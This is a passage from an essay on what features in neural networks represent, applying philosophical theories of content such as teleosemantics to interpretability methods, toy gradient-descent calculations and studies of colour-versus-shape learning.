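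A third method automates the first. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model receives examples of the feature's activations and writes an explanation of them. A model then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations, and the explanation's score depends on how closely these predictions match the real activations.

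None of the three can separate variables that coincide on the data. Take a dataset of inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, a feature with activation *A*, and two variables *U* and *V* with *U*(*x*ᵢ) = *V*(*x*ᵢ) for every *i*. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(*A*;*U*) = Σ *p*(*a*,*u*) log₂ [ *p*(*a*,*u*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*u*)) ].

Here *p*(*a*,*u*) is the share of examples on which *A* = *a* and *U* = *u*, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. Since *U* and *V* have the same value on every example, replacing *U* with *V* changes none of the shares, so I(*A*;*U*) = I(*A*;*V*). If half the training images are red squares, the red-square feature carries exactly 1 bit of information about each of its four candidates.

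A probe's accuracy is the share of examples on which its output equals the label. Since the labels for *U* and *V* are identical, every probe has the same accuracy for both. Training on either set of labels, from the same starting point and with the same random choices, also produces a probe with the same parameters, whether a researcher calls it a red probe or a square probe.

Baker and colleagues describe linear probing as a standard test of whether information is in a usable format, meaning one that later processing could easily read. This is a stronger requirement than carrying information, but it doesn't determine whether the feature represents red or square, because on these images both can be read from the same direction.

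With automated descriptions, the explanations "red" and "square" lead to the same predicted activations if the predicting model applies both words correctly. In practice the scores might differ a little because the model applies one word more reliably, but that difference would not be evidence about the feature.

Researchers now often apply these methods to the output of a sparse autoencoder instead of to single neurons. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes this as a second network that turns a layer's activations, **x**, into a much longer list of numbers, **z**, and then uses **z** to produce a reconstruction, **x̂**. Training minimises the average of ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most of the numbers in **z** towards zero, so that only a few are active at a time. This can separate responses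 that a single neuron mixes together. But neither term contains a variable for colour or shape, so the procedure gives no basis for choosing between two names that fit the same activations.

### Variables that nearly always agree

Variables that agree on almost every input are nearly as hard to tell apart as variables that always agree. Suppose *U* and *V* agree on 99.9% of inputs. A random sample of 1,000 inputs then contains, on average, one on which they differ, and about 37% of such samples contain none. A sample needs about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

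A feature that matches *U* perfectly matches *V* on 99.9% of examples. If each variable is yes half the time, the feature carries 1 bit of information about *U* and about 0.989 bits about *V*. Few researchers would choose between the two labels based on such a small difference, and they would often be right not to. If they mislabel five examples in a thousand, those errors outnumber the one example on which *U* and *V* differ.

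The feature may also be unreliable. If it follows *U* on only 80% of the inputs where the two variables differ, a single such input will point to the wrong variable one time in five. Collecting 30 of these inputs by random sampling would take about 30,000 samples. Writing or selecting inputs on which the variables differ is far more efficient, because every input is then informative.

A training set of a million examples would contain about a thousand on which *U* and *V* differ, so the network may have learned a difference that a researcher cannot detect with a thousand examples.

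### The BERT illusion and later work

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a BERT neuron that seemed to respond to song questions, dated events or characters taking out documents, depending on the dataset. A defender of the information view could say the neuron represents all three joined by "or", but each new dataset might then add another alternative.

To see how common this was, the team showed two annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets had strongly activated a neuron or a random direction, and others were drawn at random, but the annotators weren't told which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions, and 14% of those drawn at random.

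BERT places similar sentences close together, so those at the far end of any direction will often resemble each other, and each narrow dataset supplies a different group of sentences. The team also blamed the annotators, who varied in how readily they saw patterns. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly among the strongest examples. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was there for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of the top places. However, removing those sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

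The study also found some directions that kept their meaning across datasets. The team sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, chance would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs, but it appeared for 23% to 30%. For 1.9% of pairs, it appeared in all four datasets. Chance would almost never produce the trend in all four, so some of these directions do track something general. But most of the patterns visible in one dataset did not hold in the others.

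*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) cites the finding as a weakness of methods that look for concepts in dataset samples. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reduces the risk of this illusion by studying neurons that each help predict one next word, and by drawing its text from the Pile, a large mixture of smaller datasets. The strongest examples for each neuron came from at least two of those datasets, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation only in one kind of text.

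A more recent result parallels the one about random directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that common scores for automated descriptions do not distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights. A good score alone therefore cannot show that the network learned a feature.

### Errors that look like several meanings

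More varied data can expose a wrong label, but it can also lead a researcher to reject a correct one. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, johnswentworth and Petersen (2025) consider a network that does have a feature for horses. The feature would sometimes fire by mistake, for example on a cow at night. A researcher who expects a horse feature to fire on all horses and nothing else would reject the label "horse", or would call the feature polysemantic because it responds to both horses and cows. Some features that look polysemantic might therefore represent only one thing and sometimes fire by mistake.

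This argument needs a standard for calling the response to the cow an error, and correlation does not supply one. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggests looking at what training optimised the feature to do. Its readers proposed other standards.

One way to judge the feature is by the predictions it leads to. Suppose an observer's "horse" state is active and someone is about to shine a torch on the animal. If the observer confidently expects to see a horse and the light shows a cow, the prediction was wrong, and so was the state that led to it. But if the observer expects brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe the state.

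This test improves on correlation because it covers what follows from a state as well as what precedes it. It can allow for errors without reference to the past. It is harder to apply to a classifier with only two outputs, which makes no further predictions about an image.

Suppose the red-square network had two more outputs, one for the image's hue and one for the number of corners, both relying on the feature. When the feature fired on a red circle, the network would predict a red hue correctly and four corners incorrectly. That would favour "red and square" as the feature's content. But the extra outputs were trained on the same images as the feature, in which red things always had four corners, so the result may again reflect only that coincidence.

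Another reader distinguished misrepresentation from mismeasurement. If a cat feature found by a sparse autoencoder also fires on raccoons, the network's own cat detector may respond to raccoons, or the detector may be accurate and the autoencoder may have recovered it imperfectly. Later parts of the network may correct a detector's errors, so a mistake in one feature need not be a mistake by the whole network.

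A more radical reply was that a network might recognise objects perfectly using components such as "horse or night cow or submarine", if it had enough of them and combined them properly. If so, it would be a mistake to look for a single content behind each component's responses. These replies rely on imagined cases, and choosing between them for a real feature would require evidence about how the rest of the network uses it.

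### Similarity between models

Researchers might hope that agreement between networks would show what each one represents. Some have found that networks organise their inputs more similarly as they become larger and more capable, even when one processes images and another text. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that this happens because the networks are all approaching an accurate model of the same reality.

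Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that this evidence cannot show what the models represent. The usual measurement, kernel alignment, first computes how similar each model's activations are for each pair of inputs. Two models are aligned if the pairs that are similar in one are also similar in the other. They point out that this measure is also based on correlation, so it does not solve the disjunction problem.

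Suppose two networks are trained on images of red squares and blue circles. One has a feature that responds only to colour, and the other has a feature that responds only to shape. Each feature has activation 1 on red squares and 0 on blue circles, and the similarity of two images is the product of their activations. In both networks, any two red squares have a similarity of 1 and every other pair has a similarity of 0, so the networks are perfectly aligned on the training images. Adding a single red circle would break this alignment, because it would activate the colour feature but not the shape feature.

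Some of the measured agreement may also be accidental. Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that the number of possible spurious correlations grows with model size. When they corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

Agreement between very different networks is still useful evidence that a pattern does not come from the quirks of one design, as Buckner suggested. If two networks stay aligned on images of all four types, they probably group red circles in the same way. But alignment compares the networks only with each other, so two networks that both respond to colour can be as well aligned as two that both respond to shape.

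## What training selected the feature for

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain error by comparing representations to bodily organs. A heart that stops pumping is defective because its function is to pump blood. Similarly, a brain state may have the function of indicating horses, in which case it malfunctions if a cow triggers it one night. Correlation alone gives no reason to call that response an error.

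Since a theory of how thoughts first get their content can't rely on anyone's intentions, most versions take these functions from history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an etiological theory, in which a thing's function is roughly the effect for which past selection favoured things of its type. Hearts both pump blood and thump, but only pumping is a function, because our ancestors survived by it and the thumping made no difference. A thing can also have a function it cannot perform. For example, a diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it cannot secrete any.

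Training is the obvious counterpart of natural selection for an artificial network. The standard procedure, gradient descent, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. If the red-square feature persisted because it lowered the loss, we can ask what the feature did to lower it. This question is about causes, so the answer could differ for "red" and "square" even though the two properties always occurred together.

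### The frog and the bacteria

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Where frogs evolved, enough of these things were edible for the habit to benefit them. A state in the frog's visual system sets off the strike, and philosophers disagree about whether that state represents a fly, frog food, or a small, dark, moving thing. The answer determines which strikes are mistakes. A frog that strikes at an inedible pellet has misrepresented it if the content is "fly" or "food", but not if the content is "small, dark, moving thing".

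Dretske found the same difficulty in a simpler organism. By 1986 he had revised his information theory and proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. His test case was an ocean bacterium that needs to avoid oxygen. Its tiny internal magnets, called magnetosomes, respond to magnetic north and so steer it down to the oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it up into oxygenated water, where it dies.

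This is a case of error if the magnetosomes' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment. If their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, they worked correctly, even though the bacterium died. Selection favoured indicating both the field and the sediment, because the magnetosomes led bacteria to the sediment by indicating the field.

Dretske's first solution was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same distant thing, no fixed list of signs covers everything its state has the function of indicating, so only the distant thing remains as the content. Barry Loewer replied that the list is complete when the animal dies, because learning stops then. A network's list is complete when the engineers stop training it. Dretske's requirement would also deny content to states an animal has from birth, and he later dropped it as a condition for having content.

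Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* separates two problems that tend to get mixed together in these cases. The first is how to choose between causes at different distances, such as a mosquito and the pattern of light it casts on a dragonfly's retina. The second is how to choose between properties of a single thing, such as being a mosquito, being small and being nutritious. The red-square feature raises mainly the second problem, because red and square are properties of a single image.

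### Selection of and selection for

Fodor drafted a teleological theory, then abandoned it and became one of the approach's most persistent critics. He objected that selection cannot distinguish properties that always occur together. If flies were the only small, dark, moving things where frogs evolved, then snapping at small, dark, moving things helped frogs as much as snapping at flies.

The objection still applies when the properties coincide only most of the time. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, imagines a creature called Democritus with an inherited mechanism that switches on near anything orange and round and makes him eat it. Most of these things are peaches, which are good for him. To put numbers on the example, suppose that all peaches are orange and round, that he meets an orange, round thing on 20% of occasions, and that 90% of these things are peaches. Eating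 a peach adds 10 units of fitness, eating anything else orange and round subtracts 2, and his fitness doesn't change when the mechanism stays off.

If the mechanism is a peach detector, it is right about the peaches and wrong about the rest. Its average contribution to fitness is

0.2 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.1 × (−2) = 1.8 − 0.04 = 1.76.

If the feature detects orange, round things, it is never wrong, and each correct response is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8 on average. Its contribution is again 0.2 × 8.8 = 1.76. The totals must agree because the new description only counts the former false alarms, which are the same meals, as correct responses.

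A network's training loss has the same property. If the network gives output *p*(*x*ᵢ) for image *x*ᵢ and the correct label is *y*ᵢ, the loss is

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*p*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on one image. On the training images, "red" and "square" give the same *y*ᵢ every time, so every term keeps its value whichever word describes the label. The amount by which the feature lowered the loss therefore cannot favour any of the four candidates.

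The standard reply to Fodor relies on a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in 1984. He illustrated it with a toy in which balls fall through a series of layers with smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls are all green, so only green balls reach the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because size determined which balls fell through and colour did not. Selection can therefore distinguish two properties that always occur together if only one of them affects the outcome.

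Colour and shape can reach a feature by different routes. Suppose some units in an earlier layer respond to hue and others respond to corners. Training adjusts each connection to the feature according to both the signal it carried and the error in the output. If the feature's connections from the corner units are all zero, then hue alone made it fire on the training images. Because firing lowered the loss, training strengthened the connections from the hue units. Training therefore selected the feature for responding to red, even though the feature also fires on squares in those images.

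This account improves on correlation because two features with identical activations on every training image can differ in what training selected them for. Fodor extended the objection to properties that necessarily occur together, such as having three sides and having three angles. One answer is that properties with exactly the same causal powers are the same property, so there is nothing to choose between. Colour and shape don't raise this difficulty because they affect the pixels differently.

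Sober's distinction still leaves a choice, because one trait can do several things that all help it spread. Karen Neander's example is a gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. The new shape increases oxygen uptake, so the antelope can climb higher, reach richer summer pasture and become better nourished. Every step contributed to the gene's success, so selection favoured the gene for all of them. Likewise, the frog's visual state spread both because it responded to small, dark, moving things and because the frog then swallowed something nutritious.

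The colour-reading feature has a similar history. Red pixels made it fire, which raised the output for the first class. That output matched the label, so the loss fell. One can say training selected the feature either for responding to red or for picking out members of the first class. "Member of the first class" is therefore a fifth candidate for what the feature represents, and it coincides with the other four on the training images.

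When a feature responds to both hue and corners, training can strengthen both responses, because every red square has both properties. How much it strengthens each depends on how the network learns. Training has then selected the feature for its response to each property. The toy feature that adds one number for colour to one for shape matches "red or square" if its threshold is low and "red and square" if it is high. The two versions behave identically in training, so if training acts only on their outputs, it does not favour either threshold.

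Artiga sets aside contents such as "mosquito or flying pig" because he agrees with Kim Sterelny that excluding them is part of Goodman's general problem, not a special problem for theories of content. That reply is fair when nothing in the mechanism corresponds to the second half of the description. It doesn't justify setting aside "red or square" for a feature with two strong pathways and a low threshold, because either pathway alone would make that feature fire.

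### Neander's answer: what the producer responds to

Neander settles the frog's case by looking at the system that produces the representation. She says such a system has a response function, meaning that past selection favoured it for entering a certain state when a certain thing causes it to. Nutrients have no effect on a frog's eye, so selection cannot have favoured the visual system for responding to them. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. The frog can still make mistakes, for instance by entering that state in front of something large and looming. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

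Light reflected from the fly also causes the state, so Neander adds a rule about means and ends to exclude nearer causes. A state *R* has the content *C*, and not some nearer cause *P*, if two conditions hold:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing *R* in response to *C*.
2. If selection also favoured it for producing *R* in response to *P*, this was because responding to *P* was a means of responding to *C*, and not the other way round.

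The frog responds to the fly by responding to the light that reaches its retina, not the other way around, so its visual state represents the fly rather than the light.

The first condition excludes "square" for the feature that reads only hue, because that feature has never been sensitive to shape. It represents red, so firing on a red circle would not be an error. This is the clearest answer to the red-square case so far, and it uses a fact about the network that is not captured by correlations on the training images.

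If the feature responds to both hue and corners, the rule about means and ends doesn't help us choose between red and square. Both properties satisfy the first condition. Detecting corners may be a means of detecting squares, but detecting red is not a means of detecting squares, or vice versa.

The rule also makes it hard to say where in the chain of causes to stop. Suppose a program drew each training image by first choosing a class and then setting the colour and shape to match. The choice of class caused the red pixels, which caused the feature to fire. Responding to red was useful in training only as a means of responding to that choice. Read literally, the rule then moves the content back from "red" to "the program chose the first class". That choice caused both red and square, so the ambiguity returns. To keep "red" as the content, a defender of Neander would need a reason to stop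 at the properties of the image. One possible reason is that her theory is about perception, whose job is to respond to visible properties.

### Millikan's answer: what the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan determines what a representation means by looking at its consumer, the part of a system that uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger. Similarly, the prey-catching system fed frogs only when there was food where they struck, so the visual state that triggers the strike represents frog food. On her account, a representation's content is the condition that explains how its consumers succeeded on the past occasions that led to their selection.

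This theory does not require representations to be reliable. A splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as enough of them came when there was danger. To exclude nearer causes, Artiga suggests holding the representation fixed and asking what else the consumer needed to succeed. Given that the frog's internal state was already active, the pattern of light on its retina did nothing more to help it eat.

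However, success usually depends on many conditions. The frog needed oxygen and gravity, which Millikan excludes because they did not vary with the representation. It also needed the fly to be free of infection and no crow to be nearby, and critics argue that her theory adds these last two conditions to the representation's content. Artiga concludes that she can choose between near and distant causes but not between the properties of the prey. Being small, being nutritious and not being poisonous all help to explain why catching the prey benefited the animal.

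Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how Neander's theory differs from Millikan's. The kimu are creatures who are all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the state represents a lack of snorf, which she accepts, while on Neander's it represents red. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, these kimu would eagerly join them.

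The flag is a distribution shift, and Neander's label better predicts what the kimu will do. Millikan's label explains why the mechanism exists and why following it to the flag would be disastrous. An interpretability researcher might want either kind of explanation, but only Neander's kind helps predict how a feature will respond to a new input.

In the red-square network, the feature's consumers are the later layers, which turn its activation into an answer. They learned from the same images as the feature, so whenever they used it successfully, the image was red, square and a member of the first class. Looking at the consumers therefore doesn't show which of these three properties the feature represents.

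Separating the candidates requires knowing whether the network would still have been right if the image had been red but not square. That depends on how the engineers would have labelled a red circle, and they may never have decided. Even if they had privately planned to label by shape, the plan did not affect any of the training labels, so it did not affect the weights. The fact that the feature ignores corners does not settle the question either, because on Millikan's theory what a state responds to does not determine its content.

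A frog gets fed only if it swallows food, however the food looks, so ancestral frogs that struck at the wrong things went hungry. In the network's training, by contrast, nothing depended on shape separately from colour. More training could change this. If engineers later include red circles and give them the same label as blue circles, the later layers will succeed only when the image is a square. Some versions of the etiological theory count only recent selection, and on those versions an emu's wings no longer have the function of flight. The same versions imply that the feature could come to represent squares through its second round of training, even though the first round left open what it represented.

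Another way to avoid choosing between the candidates is to combine them. Nicholas Agar proposes that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving food, and the network's equivalent would be "red and square". Artiga objects that the same reasoning leads to absurdly long contents, such as a black, non-poisoned, nutritious, fitness-enhancing mosquito. He adds that avoiding indeterminacy isn't enough, since a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday would avoid it too.

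Martínez combines properties more selectively, looking for a group that some causal process keeps together, as biology does with the colour, shape and food value of peaches. This works less well for the red squares, because only the engineers' choice of images kept their colour and shape together. Bergman argues instead that a teleosemantic theory can accept several contents for one state.

### Whether training gives a network functions

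All of this assumes that training can give a feature a function. Evolution works on populations whose members vary and reproduce, but ordinary training alters a single network step by step. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore limits its evolutionary results to cases with real reproduction, selection and mutation. Teleosemantic theories often require less. Dretske held that conditioning can create functions, and Justin Garson argues that keeping some things and discarding others can count as selection even if nothing reproduces. Gradient descent fits Garson's description fairly well, since it strengthens connections that lower the loss and weakens those that raise it.

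The main dispute concerns large language models, which learn mostly from text. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that these models' training meets the selection condition. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could read the state of each of the board's 64 squares from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

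*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), from ultimate functions it may acquire in training. A model must track the board to predict Othello moves well, so tracking the board may become a function too. Their clearest case is fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which people rank the model's answers. If the raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires the function of producing them. A false answer is then a failure to perform that function, and whether an answer is false depends on the world.

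The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) states this as two conditions. An internal state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. In a blog post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that giving a model images does not automatically meet the second condition, and that a model with the wrong learning history might represent only patterns of pixels. They also suggest that some of what networks represent may match no human concept, because networks learn under unfamiliar pressures.

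*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) accepts much of this framework but draws a different conclusion. It argues that features in a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards people's beliefs, as expressed in text and raters' judgements, rather than towards the world itself.

This disagreement is another case of coinciding variables. Suppose a feature fires on false statements, and raters penalise every answer they think is false. If the raters are always right, "false" and "the raters think it false" coincide on all the examples, and the feature could represent either. If the raters sometimes err, the two variables differ on some examples, and there the reward depends on what the raters believe. Sober's distinction then supports the reading "the raters think it false", because a true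 answer they disbelieve gets no reward. The frog's case differs, since a real fly feeds the frog whatever anyone thinks of it. The argument for the raters' beliefs would not apply to a model rewarded by a program that checked each answer against the facts.

Williams (2025) raises a related worry in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* In some models, the activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours, with similar colours close together. But the arrangement might match the colours only because it matches patterns in language, which in turn match the colours. If the patterns in language explain the model's success more directly, the match with the colours is a by-product.

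Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training selects, but argues that it selects for adequate language and that the model gets its connection with the world from the raters. If a frog's detector misfires, the frog goes hungry, but if a language model's answer is false, the person rating it only gives it a lower score. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because going outside without protection would kill them, but the model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on Martian text.

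The Mars example is a weaker argument than the point about borrowing. A frog in a pond full of pellets would also keep striking at them, and teleosemantics treats this as error rather than as evidence that the frog's states lack content. Borrowing is a problem for image networks too. The red-square network receives pixels directly, but its success is measured against a label that somebody else supplied.

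*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes basing functions on present use instead of training history. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, regardless of what its training rewarded. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to this, even if nobody knows how the component works. Roman concrete, for example, lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The abstract argues that forming these structures was the minerals' function even though the Romans didn't know about them.

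One argument for this view is that interpretability researchers mostly want to know how a model will perform in its current uses, and training history matters to them only indirectly. Present use can settle some cases that training left open. If a tile factory uses the red-square network to pick out squares of any colour, a feature that tracks hue will fail at that task when the square is blue. But if all the factory's square tiles are red and all its round tiles are blue, the feature helps to find squares by tracking red, and we can again describe its contribution as detecting red or as detecting squares. Two factories could also use identical copies of the network for different purposes, so the same feature could have a different function in each.

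### Swampman and copied weights

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical replica of himself formed by the chance collision of particles. Swampman talks and acts as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on an etiological theory, which bases functions on history, no part of him has a function. If content requires functions, he has no beliefs, perceptions or desires. Many people find this very hard to accept.

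Defenders reply that an appearance of function can mislead. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembled a replica of his old car, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" did not move with the level in its "tank". The gauge would not be malfunctioning, because nothing ever gave it a function, although people would be tempted to call it broken. Millikan and Neander compare content to water. A liquid that looked and tasted exactly like water but was not H₂O would not be water, however natural the mistake. In the same way, Swampman's states could resemble beliefs without being beliefs. This reply only defends the theory against an intuition, and the case for the theory has to come from how well it explains the contents of real creatures' mental states.

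Swampman's counterpart would be a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained network. An ordinary copy of a trained network is different because it has its weights as a result of training, much as offspring inherit traits for which selection favoured their ancestors. A random match will never occur for a large model, but it is easy to produce for the toy feature. If the feature's two weights and its threshold can each take ten values, a random draw matches a given trained version once in a thousand tries on average.

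A more realistic case can arise because a network's weights are usually random when training starts. A feature might happen to track hue from the start, so that training only needs to connect it to the right output. Training did not build this feature but may have preserved it, much as natural selection preserves a trait by removing harmful mutations. If any change to the feature's weights would have raised the loss, and training would have reversed that change, there is some reason to say that training gave the feature a function. If the weights stayed the same only because nothing acted on them, the case is closer to Swampman's.

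On Millikan's theory, two networks with identical weights can differ in what they represent because they were trained on different data. Suppose one network learned from only red squares and blue circles, and another from all four combinations of these colours and shapes, labelled by colour. They happen to end up with the same weights, and each has a feature that reads only hue. On Neander's theory, both features represent red. On Millikan's, the second represents red because its consumers succeeded with red circles as well as red squares, but the first network's training does not settle whether its feature represents red or square. A researcher who had only the weights could therefore understand the mechanism completely and still be unable to work out what the feature represents on Millikan's theory.

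If a feature's function depends on its present use, the two features have the same function once someone uses both networks for the same task. A randomly generated copy used for that task would have the same function too. All three would fire on the next red circle because their weights determine that response. Their histories matter only to whether the response is correct.

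## How gradient descent chooses between coinciding variables

When a feature can respond to both hue and corners, what training selected it for depends on how much training strengthened each response. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so weights that affect the loss more change more. For a network with two inputs and one output, we can calculate the result exactly in a few lines of algebra.

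### Two inputs and one output

Let *u* measure how red an image is and *v* how square it is. The network receives two numbers, *au* and *bv*, where *a* and *b* are fixed positive numbers that set the size of each signal. It multiplies them by the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the products:

*f* = *w*₁*au* + *w*₂*bv*.

In every training example, *u* and *v* both equal *z*, which is also the correct output. The network fits all of these examples if *aw*₁ + *bw*₂ = 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights meet this condition. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the weights ⅓ and 0 give the output *u*, while the weights 0 and 1 give the output *v*.

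If *z*² averages 1, half the mean squared error is

*L* = ½*e*², where *e* = 1 − *aw*₁ − *bw*₂.

One step of gradient descent adds η*ae* to *w*₁ and η*be* to *w*₂, where η is the step size. Every step therefore changes the two weights in the ratio *a* to *b*. If both start at zero they keep this ratio, so *w*₁ = *ca* and *w*₂ = *cb* for some number *c*. Training comes to rest when *e* = 0, which makes *c* equal to 1/(*a*² + *b*²). The final output is

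*f* = (*a*²*u* + *b*²*v*) / (*a*² + *b*²).

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, this is 0.9*u* + 0.1*v*. The squares appear because a larger signal makes its weight grow faster, and the weight then multiplies that larger signal.

This output is 0.9 for a red circle (*u* = 1, *v* = 0) and 0.1 for a blue square, so it matches neither candidate. If the feature fires whenever the output passes 0.5, it fires on exactly the red images, and the output's slight dependence on shape has no effect on when it fires. With a threshold of 0.95 it fires only on red squares, and with a threshold of 0.05 it fires on anything red or square. The same weights therefore fit three of the four names, depending on the threshold.

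Without a threshold, one can say either that the feature represents redness and is slightly wrong whenever shape and colour disagree, or that it represents 0.9*u* + 0.1*v* and is never wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, with a weighted sum in place of "or". Neander's theory doesn't solve it, because training favoured the feature's response to both properties and her first condition sets no minimum strength for a response.

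When *a* = *b*, the output is (*u* + *v*)/2 and the candidates tie. Gradient descent has then produced the feature described earlier, which adds colour and shape with equal weights. The two variables play the same role in the network's structure, weights and training history. Unless something outside the network matters, such as what its users need, no fact makes the content "red" rather than "square", so it is indeterminate, not just unknown. The average of the two variables still describes the output exactly.

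Rescaling an input can change the outcome without changing the information in the data. If engineers record colour on a scale from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, *a* triples, and an equal split becomes 0.9 to 0.1. The starting weights also affect the outcome, because each step changes *bw*₁ and *aw*₂ by the same amount, η*abe*, so the difference between them stays fixed. With *a* = *b* = 1 and starting weights of 0.2 and 0, training adds 0.4 to each and ends at 0.6*u* + 0.4*v*. Since starting weights are usually random, this is one reason repeated training runs can differ.

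Depth makes the result more lopsided. Suppose each signal passes through two weights in a row, and let *s*ᵤ and *s*ᵥ be the product of the two weights on each path. The change in a weight is now also proportional to the other weight on its path, so a path that has already grown grows faster. If all four weights start at a small value ε and the steps are small, then

*s*ᵥ/ε² = (*s*ᵤ/ε²)^(*b*/*a*).

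With ε = 0.01, *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, training ends at about 0.9985*u* + 0.0015*v*. Adding one layer makes the result very close to *u* rather than a mixture, even though *v* fits the data equally well, so there is much better reason to call the feature "red".

### Colour, shape and texture

An image network receives pixels, so no single number sets the size of its colour signal. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) investigated what plays the same role in these networks. They generated a dataset called Trifeature, in which each image shows one of ten shapes, rotated and placed at random, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. With 100 versions of each combination, they had 100,000 images to draw from.

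In the main experiment, two properties coincided perfectly in the training data. In one training set of 4,900 images, for instance, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, while texture varied independently. The researchers trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify the images. A network could get every training label right by using colour alone or shape alone. They then trained probes to predict each property from the networks' activations.

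When colour and shape coincided, probes decoded colour almost perfectly from AlexNet and shape much less well. When shape and texture coincided, they decoded shape much better than texture. The order was the same in ResNet-50 and in untrained networks, where probes also decoded colour best, then shape, then texture. How easily a probe can decode a variable before training therefore seems to play the same role as *a* and *b*. Hermann and Lampinen also cite Saxe and colleagues, who showed that linear networks first learn the input variables that account for the most variance.

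In some layers of AlexNet, probes decoded the losing variable, shape, less accurately after training than before, even though shape predicted every label. The same happened to texture when it coincided with shape. In the two-input calculation, by contrast, the weight for the weaker signal never shrinks. Weights in a real network also serve other purposes, so changes that strengthen its response to colour can disturb its representation of shape. The weight decay used in training, a penalty that shrinks weights that don't help reduce the loss, may also have contributed.

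These results are a reason to expect that a feature in such a network tracks colour, and Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining an untrained network to predict, with little computation, which variable training will favour. But the probes could still decode some information about shape from networks that favoured colour. A probe's accuracy measures the information in a whole layer, so a particular feature in that layer might track either variable or both.

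"Colour" may also be too coarse a description of the variable a network learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents (programs that learn by trial and error to earn a reward) to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents then strongly preferred the gem, apparently choosing colour over shape. But when the line was green instead of red, many preferred the line.

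This happens because computers store each pixel as separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. In the green values, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while a red line has no green. An agent that had learned to find its target through those values would therefore go for a green line and ignore a red one. A researcher who had considered only "yellow" and "line" as possible targets would have missed that the agent was tracking the green values. But the choice of colour channel explained only part of the pattern. Across agents, the preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in preference for the gem over the red line.

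### Variables that a network learns equally well

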